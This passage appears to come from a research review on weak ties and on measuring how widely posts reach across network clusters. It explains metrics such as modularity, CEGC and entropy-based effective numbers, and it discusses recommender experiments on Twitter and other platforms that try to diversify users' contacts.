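In Tschofenig and Guilbeault's simulations, ties of moderate strength did the most to spread complex contagions, which they offer as the reason for LinkedIn's inverted U. The explanation is plausible, since changing jobs is a bigger decision than passing on a link. But LinkedIn's data do not show how many contacts encouraged each person. Tschofenig and Guilbeault also define weakness by a tie's position in the network, so their account does not explain why ties with the fewest messages were the most useful.

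Sharing on Facebook looked more like simple contagion. Bakshy and colleagues found that most of it followed exposure to a link from a single friend, which they attributed to how little effort sharing takes. But only 4.2 per cent of the links in the feed came from more than one friend, so people had few chances to share a link after seeing it from several. Seeing a link in the feed raised the chance of sharing it by more when several friends had posted it than when only one had.

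Tightly knit groups do not always spread complex behaviour better. Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2025), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off between reach and reinforcement*, modelled adoption as probabilistic to find when clustered networks do better than random ones. Clustering gives people repeated encouragement, but it wastes more ties on people who already know each other than a random network does.

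One exposure in each of ten clusters may be enough to spread a piece of news and still persuade nobody to join a boycott.

### Broadcasts and private messages

Even for news, the advantage of weak ties depends on how people send it. Huang, Yuan and Ji (2024), in *"The Strength of Weak Ties" Varies Across Viral Channels*, followed 500,000 users of a large social media platform for two months in 2021. Users could broadcast an article to all their friends' timelines or send it privately to one person. The researchers measured the strength of a tie by the number of chat groups the two people shared.

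They measured novelty in three ways, for both the topic of an article and its source. An article was unique if the recipient got nothing similar from other contacts in the same period, and non-redundant if it differed from what the recipient had received the month before. The third measure was how much each tie added to the variety of what the recipient read.

Weaker ties brought more novelty in broadcasts, as the theory predicts, but no significant advantage in private messages. Private messages were more novel overall than broadcasts, although people mostly sent them to closer contacts. These messages were 41 per cent more likely to come from a unique source and 19 per cent more likely to be on a unique topic.

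Huang, Yuan and Ji attribute the difference to the choices of both senders and recipients. Over 60 per cent of what people broadcast matched their own past interests, which their close friends tend to share. When people sent articles privately, they more often chose ones outside their usual interests, and they varied their choices more for close friends. Recipients were also more willing to open an unfamiliar article in a private message if a close friend had sent it.

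In a ranked feed, the author broadcasts a post, but software then selects it for particular readers, much as a friend selects an article to send privately. The platform in this study sorted its timelines purely by time, so Huang, Yuan and Ji found the weak-tie advantage only where neither a friend nor software was choosing for the individual reader. That advantage may not hold in feeds with personalised ranking.

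Their measure of uniqueness also gives little information about volume, because they divided the number of unique topics or sources by the number of articles sent. A friend who sends ten articles from an outlet that nobody else sends scores 1/10, while an acquaintance who sends one such article scores 1. And they counted only the articles in the timeline that the recipient clicked on.

### From single ties to a whole feed

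The experiments on Facebook and LinkedIn measured reshared links and new jobs, and Huang, Yuan and Ji measured novelty per tie. All three measures can stay the same while a person's feed narrows. For example, a feed of 100 posts might have 50 from close friends, covering ten subjects between them, and 50 from acquaintances, each on a subject no other post covers. That feed covers 60 subjects. If the platform switches to 80 posts from close friends, still on the same ten subjects, and 20 from acquaintances, the feed covers only 30, even though each acquaintance's post is as novel as before.

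In *User Effort and Network Structure Mediate Access to Information in Networks*, Kang and Lerman (2015) came closer to measuring that range. They estimated each account's interests using tweets from 1.9 million Twitter users, then calculated how much interests varied among the accounts each user followed. Users who followed accounts with few links to one another had access to more varied topics. Following more accounts did not always increase variety. Among the least active users, variety fell as the number of accounts they followed rose to about 100.

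The link between network position and variety was much weaker among the most active users, who had access to varied topics wherever they stood in the network. Kang and Lerman suggest that these users select the accounts they follow more carefully. Their figures describe the interests of the followed accounts, not which tweets users were shown.

An experiment on the Chinese platform WeChat did record what appeared on screen. Huang, Ji and Lin (2025), in *Algorithms vs. Peers*, divided 2.1 million users into three groups for two weeks. One group saw articles chosen by an algorithm. The other two saw articles their contacts had shared, one with the contacts' endorsements and one without. The researchers counted an article as novel if it was on a subject, out of 60, that the user had not clicked on in the previous month.

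Articles from contacts were about 1.3 per cent more likely to be novel than articles from the algorithm. Among the articles people clicked on, however, those from the algorithm were 2.8 per cent more likely to be novel than those that contacts had shared without endorsements. Huang, Ji and Lin base their argument against filter bubbles on this click result. What people were shown is more relevant to narrowing, and the algorithm showed them slightly less that was new to them. The true gap may be larger, because WeChat filled the other two groups' feeds with the algorithm's choices whenever their contacts' articles ran out. The experiment did not separate strong ties from weak ones or record how many clusters an article reached.

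## How can reach across clusters be turned into a number?

To count the clusters that a post reaches, a researcher chooses a network of users (such as who follows whom), divides it into clusters, counts each post's exposures in every cluster, and compares the counts with a baseline. Each step allows several reasonable choices, some of which change the result greatly.

### Ties between clusters

Some measures need only the first two steps, because they describe the network and ignore what travels along it. The best known is modularity. It compares the number of ties inside clusters with the number to expect if everyone kept as many ties as they have now but formed them at random. Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009), in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, write it as:

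Q = Σᵢ [eᵢ/m − (dᵢ/2m)²]

Here m is the number of ties in the network, eᵢ is the number inside cluster i, and dᵢ is the sum of its members' individual tie counts. A value near 1 means far more internal ties than chance would produce, and a value near 0 means no more than chance would produce.

In the town of nurses and farmers, suppose the three nurses form one cluster, the three farmers another, and Gwen the pharmacist a third on her own. The town has nine ties, including three among the nurses and three among the farmers. The tie counts add up to 8 for the nurses, 8 for the farmers and 2 for Gwen. Modularity is therefore 2 × [3/9 − (8/18)²] − (2/18)², or 0.26.

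Sanz-Cruzado and Castells (2018), in *Enhancing Structural Diversity in Social Networks by Recommending Weak Ties*, wanted a number that goes up when more ties cross between clusters. They call every crossing tie weak, however close the two people are, so their definition is nearer to Burt's bridging position than to Granovetter's tie strength. Their modularity complement is:

MC = (1 − Q′)/2

Q′ is modularity divided by the value it would have if every tie fell inside a cluster. For the town, Q′ is 0.44 and MC is 0.28.

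MC depends on how many ties cross, but hardly at all on where they go. If every crossing tie on a platform joins the same two clusters, the other clusters remain cut off. Sanz-Cruzado and Castells therefore added the community edge Gini complement (CEGC), which is based on the index economists use for income inequality. The Gini index is 0 when all counts are equal and 1 when a single count holds everything. To get the CEGC, an analyst counts the ties between each pair of clusters, adds one more count for all the ties inside clusters, and sorts the n counts from the smallest, z₁, to the largest, zₙ:

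CEGC = 1 − [1/(n − 1)] × Σᵢ (2i − n − 1) × zᵢ/m

Take an invented network of three clusters, with 20 ties inside each and 30 crossing ties.

| Where the 30 crossing ties go | MC | CEGC |
|---|---|---|
| All between the same two clusters | 0.257 | 0.222 |
| Ten between each pair of clusters | 0.250 | 0.444 |

CEGC doubles when the crossing ties spread out, while MC falls slightly. The two measures also disagreed on real data. Sanz-Cruzado and Castells added ten recommended links per user to a network of about 10,000 Twitter users. Links to the most popular accounts gave a higher MC than links to random accounts (0.295 against 0.280), because they often led outside the user's own cluster. But the popular accounts belonged to only a few clusters, so random links gave the higher CEGC (0.090 against 0.061).

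A high CEGC is not always desirable. It reaches 1 only when the total number of ties inside clusters is no greater than the number between any one pair of clusters. With three clusters, three-quarters of all ties would have to cross, and it would make little sense to call the groups clusters. Sanz-Cruzado and Castells (2022) published open-source code for both modularity and the CEGC in *RELISON*, so anyone who has the network can compute them.

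### Counting a post's exposures

The phone study by Onnela and colleagues showed that ties can keep a network connected while carrying little information. A measure of what people see therefore has to count exposures.

The simplest such measure is the cross-cluster share, the fraction of a post's exposures that fall outside its author's own cluster. If a platform has four clusters of equal size and a post gets 1,000 exposures, 970 in the author's cluster and 10 in each of the others, its cross-cluster share is 3 per cent. Like MC, this share does not show how the outside exposures were distributed. If 300 of the 1,000 exposures fell outside the author's cluster, the share would be 30 per cent whether they all went to one other cluster or were divided among three.

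Entropy takes the whole spread into account. If pₖ is the fraction of a post's exposures that fall in cluster k, the entropy is:

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

Entropy (H) measures how hard it is to guess which cluster a randomly chosen exposure came from. It is 0 when all exposures come from one cluster, and highest when every cluster has an equal share. Its units mean little to most people, so ecologists and others convert it to exp(H), the effective number of clusters. This is the number of equally served clusters that would produce the same entropy.

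For the post with 970 exposures in its home cluster, H is 0.168 and exp(H) is about 1.18, so the post effectively reached little more than one cluster. If each of the four clusters had 250 exposures, H would be 1.386 and exp(H) would be 4.

Ramaciotti Morales, Lamarche-Perrin and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Diversity in Heterogeneous Information Networks*, place exp(H) in a family of measures that differ in how much weight they give to the largest group:

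D_α = (Σₖ pₖ^α)^(1/(1−α))

At α = 0, the measure is the number of clusters with at least one exposure. As α approaches 1, it becomes exp(H). At α = 2, it is one divided by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to measure market concentration. As α grows without limit, it depends only on the largest cluster.

| Exposures in the four clusters | Plain count | exp(H) | α = 2 | Largest cluster only |
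|---|---|---|---|---|
| 970, 10, 10, 10 | 4 | 1.18 | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| 700, 300, 0, 0 | 2 | 1.84 | 1.72 | 1.43 |
| 700, 100, 100, 100 | 4 | 2.56 | 1.92 | 1.43 |
| 250, 250, 250, 250 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

*Early Warning Analysis for Social Diffusion Events* (2012) counted the blog communities in which at least one post mentioned a meme. Twelve hours after the meme appeared, this plain count was the best of several predictors of its success. The count would be a poor target for a platform, however, because one exposure in each cluster is enough for the maximum score.

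Entropy can also mislead, depending on how analysts rescale it. Park divides the entropy of the news categories a person sees by the logarithm of the number of categories that occur, so the result cannot exceed 1. Applied to clusters, this method would give a score of 1 to a post with 500 exposures in each of two clusters, because it leaves out the two clusters with none.

The effective number avoids this problem, and it also adds up sensibly. Ramaciotti Morales and colleagues imagine a library with three bookcases, each containing three types of book in the proportions 10, 20 and 70 per cent, with no type in more than one bookcase. The library has to discard two bookcases. One common index, the probability that two random books differ in type, is 0.82 for the whole library, 0.46 for the bookcase it keeps and 0.73 for the two it discards. By these figures, the library has kept 56 per cent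 of its diversity and lost 89 per cent. The effective numbers, exp(H), are 6.69, 2.23 and 4.46, so the library has kept a third and lost two-thirds. Similarly, a post that served twice as many clusters in the same proportions would have twice the effective number.

### Choosing a baseline

Real clusters differ in size. Suppose the first of the four clusters contains 70 per cent of users and the others 10 per cent each. If the platform showed a post to 1,000 users at random, about 700 would be in the large cluster and 100 in each small one, and exp(H) would be about 2.56. A score of 4 would mean that the small clusters made up a far larger share of the post's viewers than of the platform's users.

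Cross-cluster reach allows for this by dividing by the baseline:

cross-cluster reach = exp(H of the post) / exp(H of the baseline)

The ratio still has a blind spot. A post with 700 exposures in one of the small clusters and 100 in each of the others has a reach of 1, exactly as if the platform had shown it at random. To catch this, an analyst has to compare the post with the baseline cluster by cluster. Ramaciotti Morales and colleagues describe a "relative" diversity that does so. With qₖ as the fraction of exposures the baseline puts in cluster k, it is:

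mismatch = exp(Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ))

It equals 1 when the post matches the baseline in every cluster, and rises as the two diverge.

| Exposures, with the large cluster first | exp(H) | Cross-cluster reach | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 970, 10, 10, 10 | 1.18 | 0.46 | 1.28 |
| 700, 100, 100, 100 | 2.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100, 700, 100, 100 | 2.56 | 1.00 | 3.21 |
| 250, 250, 250, 250 | 4.00 | 1.56 | 1.54 |

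An analyst needs reach as well as mismatch, because mismatch alone does not show whether a post spread more or less widely than the baseline. For example, the evenly spread post has a higher mismatch than the one that mostly stayed in the large cluster.

exp(H) also depends on the number of exposures. With four equal clusters, a post shown to three people at random has an average exp(H) of 2.25 rather than 4, because three people can cover at most three clusters and will often share one. Posts with small audiences would therefore look confined to a few clusters even if nothing had limited their spread. This can be corrected by giving the baseline the same number of exposures as the post, or by comparing all posts at the same point in their spread.

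Weng, Menczer and Ahn (2013), in *Virality Prediction and Community Structure in Social Networks*, did the latter in the closest precedent for cross-cluster reach. They used a month of English-language tweets from 2012 and a network of about 595,000 users, linked when both followed each other. For each new hashtag, they took the first 50 tweets and calculated the entropy of those tweets, and of the people who wrote them, over clusters. They then compared the results with four simulated baselines:

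- Everyone is equally likely to use the hashtag, whoever they know.
- The hashtag passes along ties, and one contact is enough.
- It passes along ties, but repeated contact makes people more likely to use it.
- It passes along ties, and people prefer hashtags that others in their own cluster use.

Most hashtags were at least as concentrated as in the third or fourth simulation. The few that became very popular were as concentrated as in the second, which was still more than in the first, because even a hashtag that spreads easily has to follow the ties people have. Clusters would therefore seem to have held the popular hashtags back if the first simulation were the baseline, but not if the second were.

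Feeds require a similar choice of baseline. A farmer's post may reach only farmers because only farmers follow its author. Its reach is low compared with all users, but normal compared with the author's followers. To isolate the effect of ranking, an analyst needs a baseline that already reflects whom people choose to follow, such as a chronological feed of the same accounts.

Weng and colleagues also found that information about a hashtag's spread across clusters made their predictions of which hashtags would rank in the top tenth by number of users over three times as precise. They suggest that a hashtag confined to a few clusters may interest only people in those clusters. Low reach can therefore reflect a post's subject as well as the feed's ranking. Their figures also leave out everyone who saw a hashtag without using it, but a measure of exposure has to include them.

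### Why depth is not breadth

Research on viral content offers another measure of spread. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, drew a tree for each item that people posted on Twitter, with a line from every person who reposted it to the person they probably got it from. An item's structural virality is the average distance between all pairs of people in its tree:

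ν = [1/(n(n − 1))] × Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ

Here n is the number of people in the tree and dᵢⱼ is the number of steps between persons i and j. If 999 people repost directly from one celebrity, almost every pair is two steps apart, so ν is about 2. If 1,000 people pass the item along a single chain, ν is about 334.

Goel and colleagues considered counting the generations in the tree, but one long chain attached to a huge broadcast would make that count large. Averaging everyone's distance from the original poster has a similar problem. If an item passes through ten people and then reaches a celebrity with a million followers, the average is large even though one person did most of the spreading.

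Structural virality is a good description of how an item travelled, but not of how many clusters it reached. The 1,000 people in the single file could all be nurses, while the celebrity's followers could be evenly divided among four clusters.

On Twitter, an item's popularity had little relation to the length of its repost chains. Goel and colleagues examined nearly 220,000 trees with at least 100 people each, out of about a billion. The correlation between popularity and structural virality was 0.2 for news and close to zero for the other types of item. Even among images and videos with at least 10,000 reposts, the median structural virality was below 3, compared with between 7 and 8 for petitions. A platform that measured breadth by structural virality would give low scores to most of its popular images and videos, however many groups had seen them.

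*Go viral or go broadcast?* (2020) points out that the formula also ignores who posted the item first. Suppose one person in a tree of five is linked to the other four. Structural virality is 1.6 whether that person posted the item and broadcast it to the other four, or one of the four posted it and the central person passed it on to the remaining three. When a recommender sends a post directly to strangers, it may get a million exposures without a repost, so there is no tree to measure.

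### What reach cannot detect

Even a perfect measure of reach would miss some forms of narrowing. Imagine a platform with two clusters of equal size and two topics. Mutual information measures how much an observer learns about the topic of an exposure from the cluster it occurred in:

I = Σ P(t, k) × log₂ [P(t, k) / (P(t) × P(k))]

P(t, k) is the fraction of all exposures that involve both topic t and cluster k, P(t) is the fraction that involve topic t, and P(k) is the fraction that involve cluster k. If each cluster sees only its own topic, knowing the cluster is enough to identify the topic, and mutual information is 1 bit, the amount of information needed to answer one yes-or-no question. If everyone sees the same topic, or both topics equally, knowing the cluster doesn't help identify the topic, and mutual information is 0.

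| What people see | Mutual information | Clusters reached per topic | Topics per person | Topics on the platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each cluster sees only its own topic | 1 bit | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Everyone sees the same topic | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Everyone sees both topics equally | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| In each cluster, half the people see only one topic and half see only the other | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

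Reach clearly shows the sorting in the first row. But it is the same in the second row, which is convergence, and the third, which is a healthy mix. The fourth row could result from each person's diet narrowing separately, as with the anime viewer, and reach misses that too. Reach therefore needs a measure of each person's diversity beside it. Distinguishing the second row from the fourth requires a third measure, of how much variety the platform shows overall.

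Average reach and mutual information are closely related. The mathematician Tom Leinster sets out the relation in *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), using measures that ecologists developed in *How to partition diversity* (2014) for species living in several habitats. With posts in place of species and clusters in place of habitats, it becomes:

average clusters reached per post × effective number of isolated clusters = effective number of clusters

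The average is a geometric mean in which posts with more exposures count for more. The effective number of isolated clusters is 2^I, where I is measured in bits and calculated over posts. Suppose each cluster on the four-cluster platform produced a quarter of the posts, and every post had 970 exposures in its home cluster and 10 in each of the others. The average post would reach 1.18 clusters, and the platform would be as divided as one with 4/1.18, or 3.38, isolated clusters. When cluster sizes stay the same, average reach falls exactly as sorting rises.

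Analysts have to decide whether to count posts or topics. If the nurses and the farmers read about the same flood in two different local newspapers, each article reaches one cluster and the topic reaches both. Counting posts would treat this as sorting, while counting topics would not, but would miss any difference in the articles' content.

Yang and colleagues have already used suitable companion measures in their simulations of recommenders: the entropy of the categories each user was shown, the overlap between different users' lists, the share of all items shown to at least one user, and how unevenly exposures were divided among those items. The last two detect convergence well. In another simulation, *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026) compared a chronological feed with one ranked by popularity. Ranking by popularity cut the share of posts recommended to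 anyone from 38.4 per cent to 1.8 per cent and raised the Gini index of recommendations per post from 0.68 to 0.99. The few posts still recommended could have reached every cluster, so measuring reach across clusters alone might not have revealed this narrowing.

Combining the numbers into one tends to hide what they show separately. Anwar and colleagues give each item a position on a scale of genres and define the filter bubble effect as:

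variance of users' average positions / average variance within each user's consumption

When each cluster in the two-topic example sees only its own topic, this ratio has a denominator of zero and is infinite. When everyone sees the same topic, the numerator and denominator are both zero, so the ratio is undefined. Anwar and colleagues therefore measure homogenization separately, as the lack of variety in all users' combined consumption.

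### Where the clusters come from

All these numbers depend on which people the analyst groups together. Herbert Gans made a similar objection to Granovetter's account of the West End, where planners had drawn the boundary.

The most obvious source of clusters is the follow graph, the record of who follows whom. Weng and colleagues kept only mutual ties because they considered these more stable. Follows change slowly, which makes the clusters easier to compare over time, but people often follow accounts they no longer read.

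Interactions are more up to date. *Inside the echo chamber* (2024) linked Twitter users who had replied to, quoted or retweeted one another on a given topic. It counted a group of two or more users as an echo chamber if each could be reached from every other by following the links in their direction. Under that rule, two people who only insulted each other in replies would form an echo chamber. Retweets alone would usually be a better sign of agreement.

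A third approach groups people by what they watch or read, even if they have no ties to each other. *Two-Dimensional Structural Characterization of Music Genre Communities in Playlist Co-occurrence Networks* (2026) did something similar with musicians, linking artists who appeared on the same playlists. Grouping people this way would suit a platform such as TikTok, where much of what people see comes from accounts they do not follow, but it can be circular. If a feed shows angling videos to one set of users and baking videos to another, their viewing histories will form two clusters, and the videos will seem to stay inside clusters that the feed itself created.

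Political lean is easier to explain to the public. *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* (2024), an audit of Twitter's friend recommendations, combined the structure of each test account's follow network with labels for the partisanship of the accounts in it. These labels do not depend on a clustering algorithm, but they reveal only political sorting. If the nurses and the farmers vote the same way, their feeds could separate completely without changing the measure.

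Language can matter more than any of these. A post in Portuguese that reaches only people who read Portuguese will have low reach across clusters built from who follows whom, and few people would want the platform to correct that.

The number of clusters also changes the result. A post with 400, 400, 100 and 100 exposures in four clusters has an exp(H) of 3.30. If the analyst merges the first two clusters, exp(H) drops to 1.89. Merging clusters can never raise exp(H), so figures based on different numbers of clusters are not comparable.

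### The same network, different clusters

Analysts who have chosen a network usually leave the clustering to software, and many programs look for the division with the highest modularity. In the town, putting Gwen with the nurses raises modularity from 0.26 to 0.27, and putting her with the farmers raises it by exactly the same amount. No other division does better, so the software has to pick one arbitrarily. A post that reached only Gwen and the nurses would then count as reaching one cluster or two, depending on which division the software picked.

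In large networks there are many more such choices. Good and colleagues show that if a network consists of k loosely connected groups, there are at least 2^(k−1) ways to combine them that score nearly as high as the best division. With 20 groups of similar size, there are more than 500,000 ways, and merging any two groups lowers modularity by at most 0.005. In three real networks of chemical reactions in cells, high-scoring divisions differed even in which members they placed in the largest clusters.

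Modularity can also hide small clusters, a problem known as the resolution limit. Good and colleagues describe a ring of 24 groups. Each group has five members who all know one another, and a single tie joins it to the next group. Treating every group as a cluster gives a modularity of 0.8674, but merging them in pairs gives 0.8712. With 22 groups or fewer, merging would not raise the score. Two groups can therefore become one cluster because the network has grown elsewhere, even if their own ties haven't changed. On a growing platform, this could alter measured reach while people's feeds stayed the same.

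*A Survey of Community Detection from an Operations Research Perspective* (2026) treats both problems as inherent to modularity and as reasons for caution rather than for abandoning it. Switching methods does not remove the uncertainty. *Probabilistic linkage with graphs* (2026) notes that four popular methods (Louvain, Leiden, Infomap and label propagation) all involve chance and may give different clusters on each run. For Louvain and Leiden, the analyst must also choose a resolution setting. In one version of Leiden, a setting of 0.1 means that at least a tenth of all possible ties inside a cluster should exist. Higher settings give more clusters of smaller size.

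Clusters that stay the same when a method is repeated can still depend on its settings and on the data sampled. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026), a study of non-consensual sexual images on X, used Leiden to group features that occurred together in 1,526 conversations. The network was very small, with 20 links. The study found the same four clusters in all 1,000 runs with different random starting points. But a lower resolution merged two of the clusters, and a higher one split two features off from one of those two. The original clusters reappeared exactly in only 66 per cent of new random samples drawn from the conversations.

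Consensus clustering reduces the role of chance. The analyst runs a method many times, records how often each pair of users lands in the same cluster, links the pairs that do so more often than some threshold, and clusters the resulting network. The playlist study did this with 100 runs of Leiden and got a stable answer after one round. It also tried resolutions from 0.3 to 5 and found that the main clusters held between 0.5 and 1.5. *Quality, Stability, and Selection* (2026) had less success with a network of trust ratings between users of the website Advogato. Its eight independent consensus clusterings agreed more closely as the number of runs behind each rose from 8 to 1,024. On a scale where 1 means identical clusters, though, agreement reached only 0.857 or 0.931, depending on the threshold.

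Comparisons seem to hold up better than absolute values when the clustering method changes. Sanz-Cruzado and Castells tried several methods and found that the choice made little difference to how recommenders compared. Weng and colleagues got similar results from two very different clustering methods, and from networks of retweets and mentions instead of follows. *Declining Modularity of Intellectual Bases During the Emergence of Research Areas* (2026), which studies the older papers that new research cites, found that two methods gave quite different levels of modularity and numbers of clusters, but both detected the same later rise in one field.

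This is encouraging for a measure of narrowing, which has to detect a fall in reach, not its absolute level. The analyst should draw the clusters from data that predate the study period and keep them fixed throughout. Otherwise reach could drop just because the software split a cluster differently in June than in January. Fixed clusters go out of date as people change jobs, move house and take up new interests, so a study lasting years would need to redraw them periodically and report reach under both the old and the new clusters for the months when they overlap.

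## What happens when a recommender is tuned to cross clusters?

A platform that wanted posts to cross clusters could start by changing which accounts it suggests users follow. Sanz-Cruzado and Castells tried this with Twitter data in 2018, and their study is the closest precedent for using weak-tie theory to steer a recommender. They scored the network that each set of suggestions would produce, altered the suggestions to raise the score, and simulated which tweets would then reach people.

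### Eight ways to suggest a contact

The study used two samples of about 10,000 Twitter users each. The first contained every tweet its users posted between 16 June and 16 July 2015, and the second contained each user's latest 200 tweets. A link ran from one user to another if the first had replied to, mentioned or retweeted the second. The Louvain method divided the first sample into eight clusters and the second into ten.

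In the one-month sample, each recommender used the first three weeks of links to suggest ten new contacts per user. A suggestion counted as correct if the user interacted with that person in the remaining days. Sanz-Cruzado and Castells then added every suggested link to the network, correct or not, and calculated MC, which rises as more ties connect different clusters, and CEGC, which also rises as those ties are spread more widely.

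| Whom the recommender suggests | Correct per 1,000 suggestions | MC | CEGC |
|---|---|---|---|
| People whom similar users interact with (matrix factorisation) | 62.5 | 0.155 | 0.045 |
| People reached by random walks through the network (SALSA, which Twitter used) | 57.7 | 0.166 | 0.045 |
| People with shared contacts, where contacts who know few others count for more (Adamic-Adar) | 50.5 | 0.149 | 0.041 |
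| People with the most shared contacts | 47.6 | 0.146 | 0.040 |
| The most popular people | 23.4 | 0.295 | 0.061 |
| People with the highest overlap of contacts (Jaccard) | 16.9 | 0.146 | 0.043 |
| People whose contacts tweet about similar things | 15.6 | 0.165 | 0.050 |
| People picked at random | 0.6 | 0.280 | 0.090 |
| Nobody (the network as it was) | – | 0.146 | 0.039 |

The six personalised recommenders barely changed MC. In the 200-tweet sample, the three that look for shared contacts lowered it slightly. Granovetter's theory would predict this, since two people with many contacts in common usually belong to the same cluster already.

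Random suggestions nearly doubled MC and more than doubled CEGC, although fewer than one in a thousand was correct. A platform could therefore get an excellent score by suggesting people who don't interest its users. Suggesting the most popular accounts also beat every personalised recommender on both scores. But suggesting the same few celebrities to everyone encourages convergence, so in this case the scores improve as one form of narrowing gets worse.

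The accuracy test counts only contacts that users made without seeing the suggestion, so it undervalues suggestions of strangers whom users might be glad to follow but would never have found. This seems unlikely to explain a hundredfold gap between matrix factorisation and chance.

### Trading accuracy for crossing ties

Sanz-Cruzado and Castells looked for a compromise. For each user they took the 100 best suggestions from matrix factorisation, the most accurate recommender, and picked ten of them using a combined score:

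(1 − λ) × predicted relevance + λ × diversity of the whole network

At λ = 0 the original top ten stay in place, and at λ = 1 only diversity counts. The diversity term depends on everyone's suggestions. For instance, a tie between the nurses and the farmers adds less to CEGC if the program has already suggested many such ties to other people. The program therefore worked through the users one at a time. For each place in a user's top ten, it found the lower-ranked candidate who would improve the combined score most, and swapped that candidate in only if the score went up.

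The experiment raised λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and tested three versions of the diversity term: MC, CEGC, and the share of friend-of-a-friend paths whose two ends have no direct link. With all three, accuracy fell as diversity rose. Optimizing for CEGC produced about as many ties between clusters as optimizing for MC, but spread them over more pairs of clusters.

### Which tweets the new contacts would bring

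More crossing ties are of little use if they carry the same tweets as the old ones, so Sanz-Cruzado and Castells simulated how real tweets would spread through each altered network. In each round, every user posts one of their tweets, and everyone with a link to them receives it. Recipients pass it on if they retweeted it in real life. The simulation ends when no tweets are left to post or pass on.

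They measured three things:

- Hashtag diversity is how evenly hashtags reach people. It is highest when every hashtag reaches the same number of users.
- Novelty is the share of the hashtags a user receives that the user has never tweeted.
- Speed is the total number of tweets that users receive.

Aiming for CEGC raised hashtag diversity most for a given loss of accuracy. Aiming for MC eventually reached a similar level of diversity in the one-month sample, but with a greater loss of accuracy, and it did not reach that level in the 200-tweet sample. All three versions raised novelty by similar amounts. Speed dropped in the 200-tweet sample and both rose and fell in the one-month sample, so the gain in diversity was not simply a result of people receiving more tweets.

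The gain was also small. On a scale from 0 to 1, hashtag diversity stayed between about 0.40 and 0.43 in both samples at every setting of λ. The measure cannot detect whether different groups see different hashtags. If half the hashtags reached only nurses and the other half only farmers, in equal numbers, diversity would be as high as if every hashtag reached everyone. The experiment therefore supports the modest claim that well-spread crossing ties make hashtags' audiences a little more equal in size.

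Even that depends on two generous assumptions. The first is that users accept all ten suggestions, which Sanz-Cruzado and Castells call unrealistic. In the one-month sample, this adds about 95,000 links to a network of 170,000. The second is that every tweet reaches everyone linked to its author, with no ranked feed filtering what they see.

The retweet rule works in the opposite direction, because a tweet that arrives through a new link can travel further only if its recipient had found and retweeted it by some other route. The simulation therefore leaves out the case that matters most to Granovetter, in which someone hears about something only through an acquaintance and then tells their friends.

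### New users on Twitter

In 2016 Twitter ran an experiment that varied the suggestions it made to new users, who could accept or ignore each one (Su, Kamath and colleagues, 2019, *An Experimental Study of Structural Diversity in Social Networks*). Structural diversity is the extent to which a person's contacts belong to separate groups. Earlier studies had found that people with more diverse contacts were more likely to join a platform and keep using it, but nobody knew whether the diversity was the cause.

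The researchers started with 4.2 million new users. Twitter already had a list of accounts to suggest to each of them, made up largely of their phone and email contacts and those people's friends. The researchers linked accounts on the list that had many followers in common, which split it into separate groups. About 500,000 users had lists with three groups large enough for the experiment. Twitter randomly assigned these users to four conditions:

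- 20 suggestions from the largest group
- 10 from each of the two largest groups
- 7 from each of the two largest groups and 6 from the third
- Twitter's usual suggestions

Users could follow as many accounts as they liked. Only about 2 per cent followed exactly the 20 accounts at the top of the list, many of them probably by pressing a "follow all" button. Among these users the experiment worked as planned. The average similarity between the accounts they followed was 0.084 in the one-group condition and 0.051 in the three-group condition, and the gap lasted. Among users who followed 30 accounts, however, diversity was much the same in every condition, because they had added ten accounts of their own choosing. This makes the assumption of full acceptance seem even more doubtful.

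Su and colleagues found no detectable difference between the conditions in the main outcome, whether users visited Twitter between 90 and 120 days after joining. On a scale where 1 is the average retention of users who followed exactly 20 accounts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the most and least similar conditions ran from −0.04 to 0.07. They also found no significant difference in how much people tweeted or liked in their first 30 days. In observational data, by contrast, people with more diverse contacts stayed longer. That link was much weaker among users with the three-group lists, which suggests that the kinds of people who form diverse networks also tend to stay on Twitter, rather than that diversity makes them stay.

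A platform that suggests more varied contacts might therefore lose few users, though the interval leaves room for a difference of several per cent, which would matter to a large company. The result also means that a platform that tracks only retention, tweets and likes could make its users' networks more or less diverse without noticing.

The result comes from roughly 2,500 people per condition who chose to follow all 20 people they were offered and may be unusual in other ways. Selecting them after random assignment could also have biased the comparison, although similar shares of each condition (1.8 to 2.1 per cent) followed all 20. Like LinkedIn's experiments on suggested connections, this experiment varied people's contacts but did not record what then appeared in their feeds.

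### Diversity during training

Sanz-Cruzado and Castells re-ranked the output of a recommender trained only for accuracy. Yoshida (2025), in *Community-Aware Two-Stage Diversification for Social Media User Recommendation with Graph Neural Networks*, also builds diversity into the training. A graph neural network represents each user as a set of numbers, which it calculates partly from the numbers of the user's contacts. Users with many contacts in one cluster therefore end up with numbers similar to those of everyone else in that cluster. Yoshida's first stage reduces this effect by training on a varied selection of each user's contacts and giving small clusters extra weight. The second stage re-ranks the suggestions to include more clusters and avoid repeating the same ones.

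Yoshida tested the method on records of 23,397 Twitter users who retweeted one another during the Black Lives Matter protests of June 2020 and 45,231 Reddit users who discussed politics. The table gives results on Twitter for lists of 100 suggested people. The accuracy score gives more credit to correct suggestions near the top of the list. One rival method, from Tang, Huang and Sang's *Mitigating Filter Bubble from the Perspective of Community Detection* (2025), also uses clusters to diversify suggestions.

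| Method | Suggestions from the user's own cluster | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| A recent recommender built for accuracy alone | 95.6% | 0.114 |
| Re-ranking for MC, after Sanz-Cruzado and Castells | 85.2% | 0.101 |
| Tang, Huang and Sang | 75.6% | 0.103 |
| Yoshida's first stage, followed by a random shuffle | 75.6% | 0.092 |
| Yoshida's full method | 67.8% | 0.105 |

The full method crossed clusters most often and lost about 8 per cent of the accuracy score. A random shuffle crossed them as often as Tang, Huang and Sang's purpose-built method but lost 19 per cent. As in 2018, crossing was easy, and the hard part was finding people in other clusters whom users would want to know.

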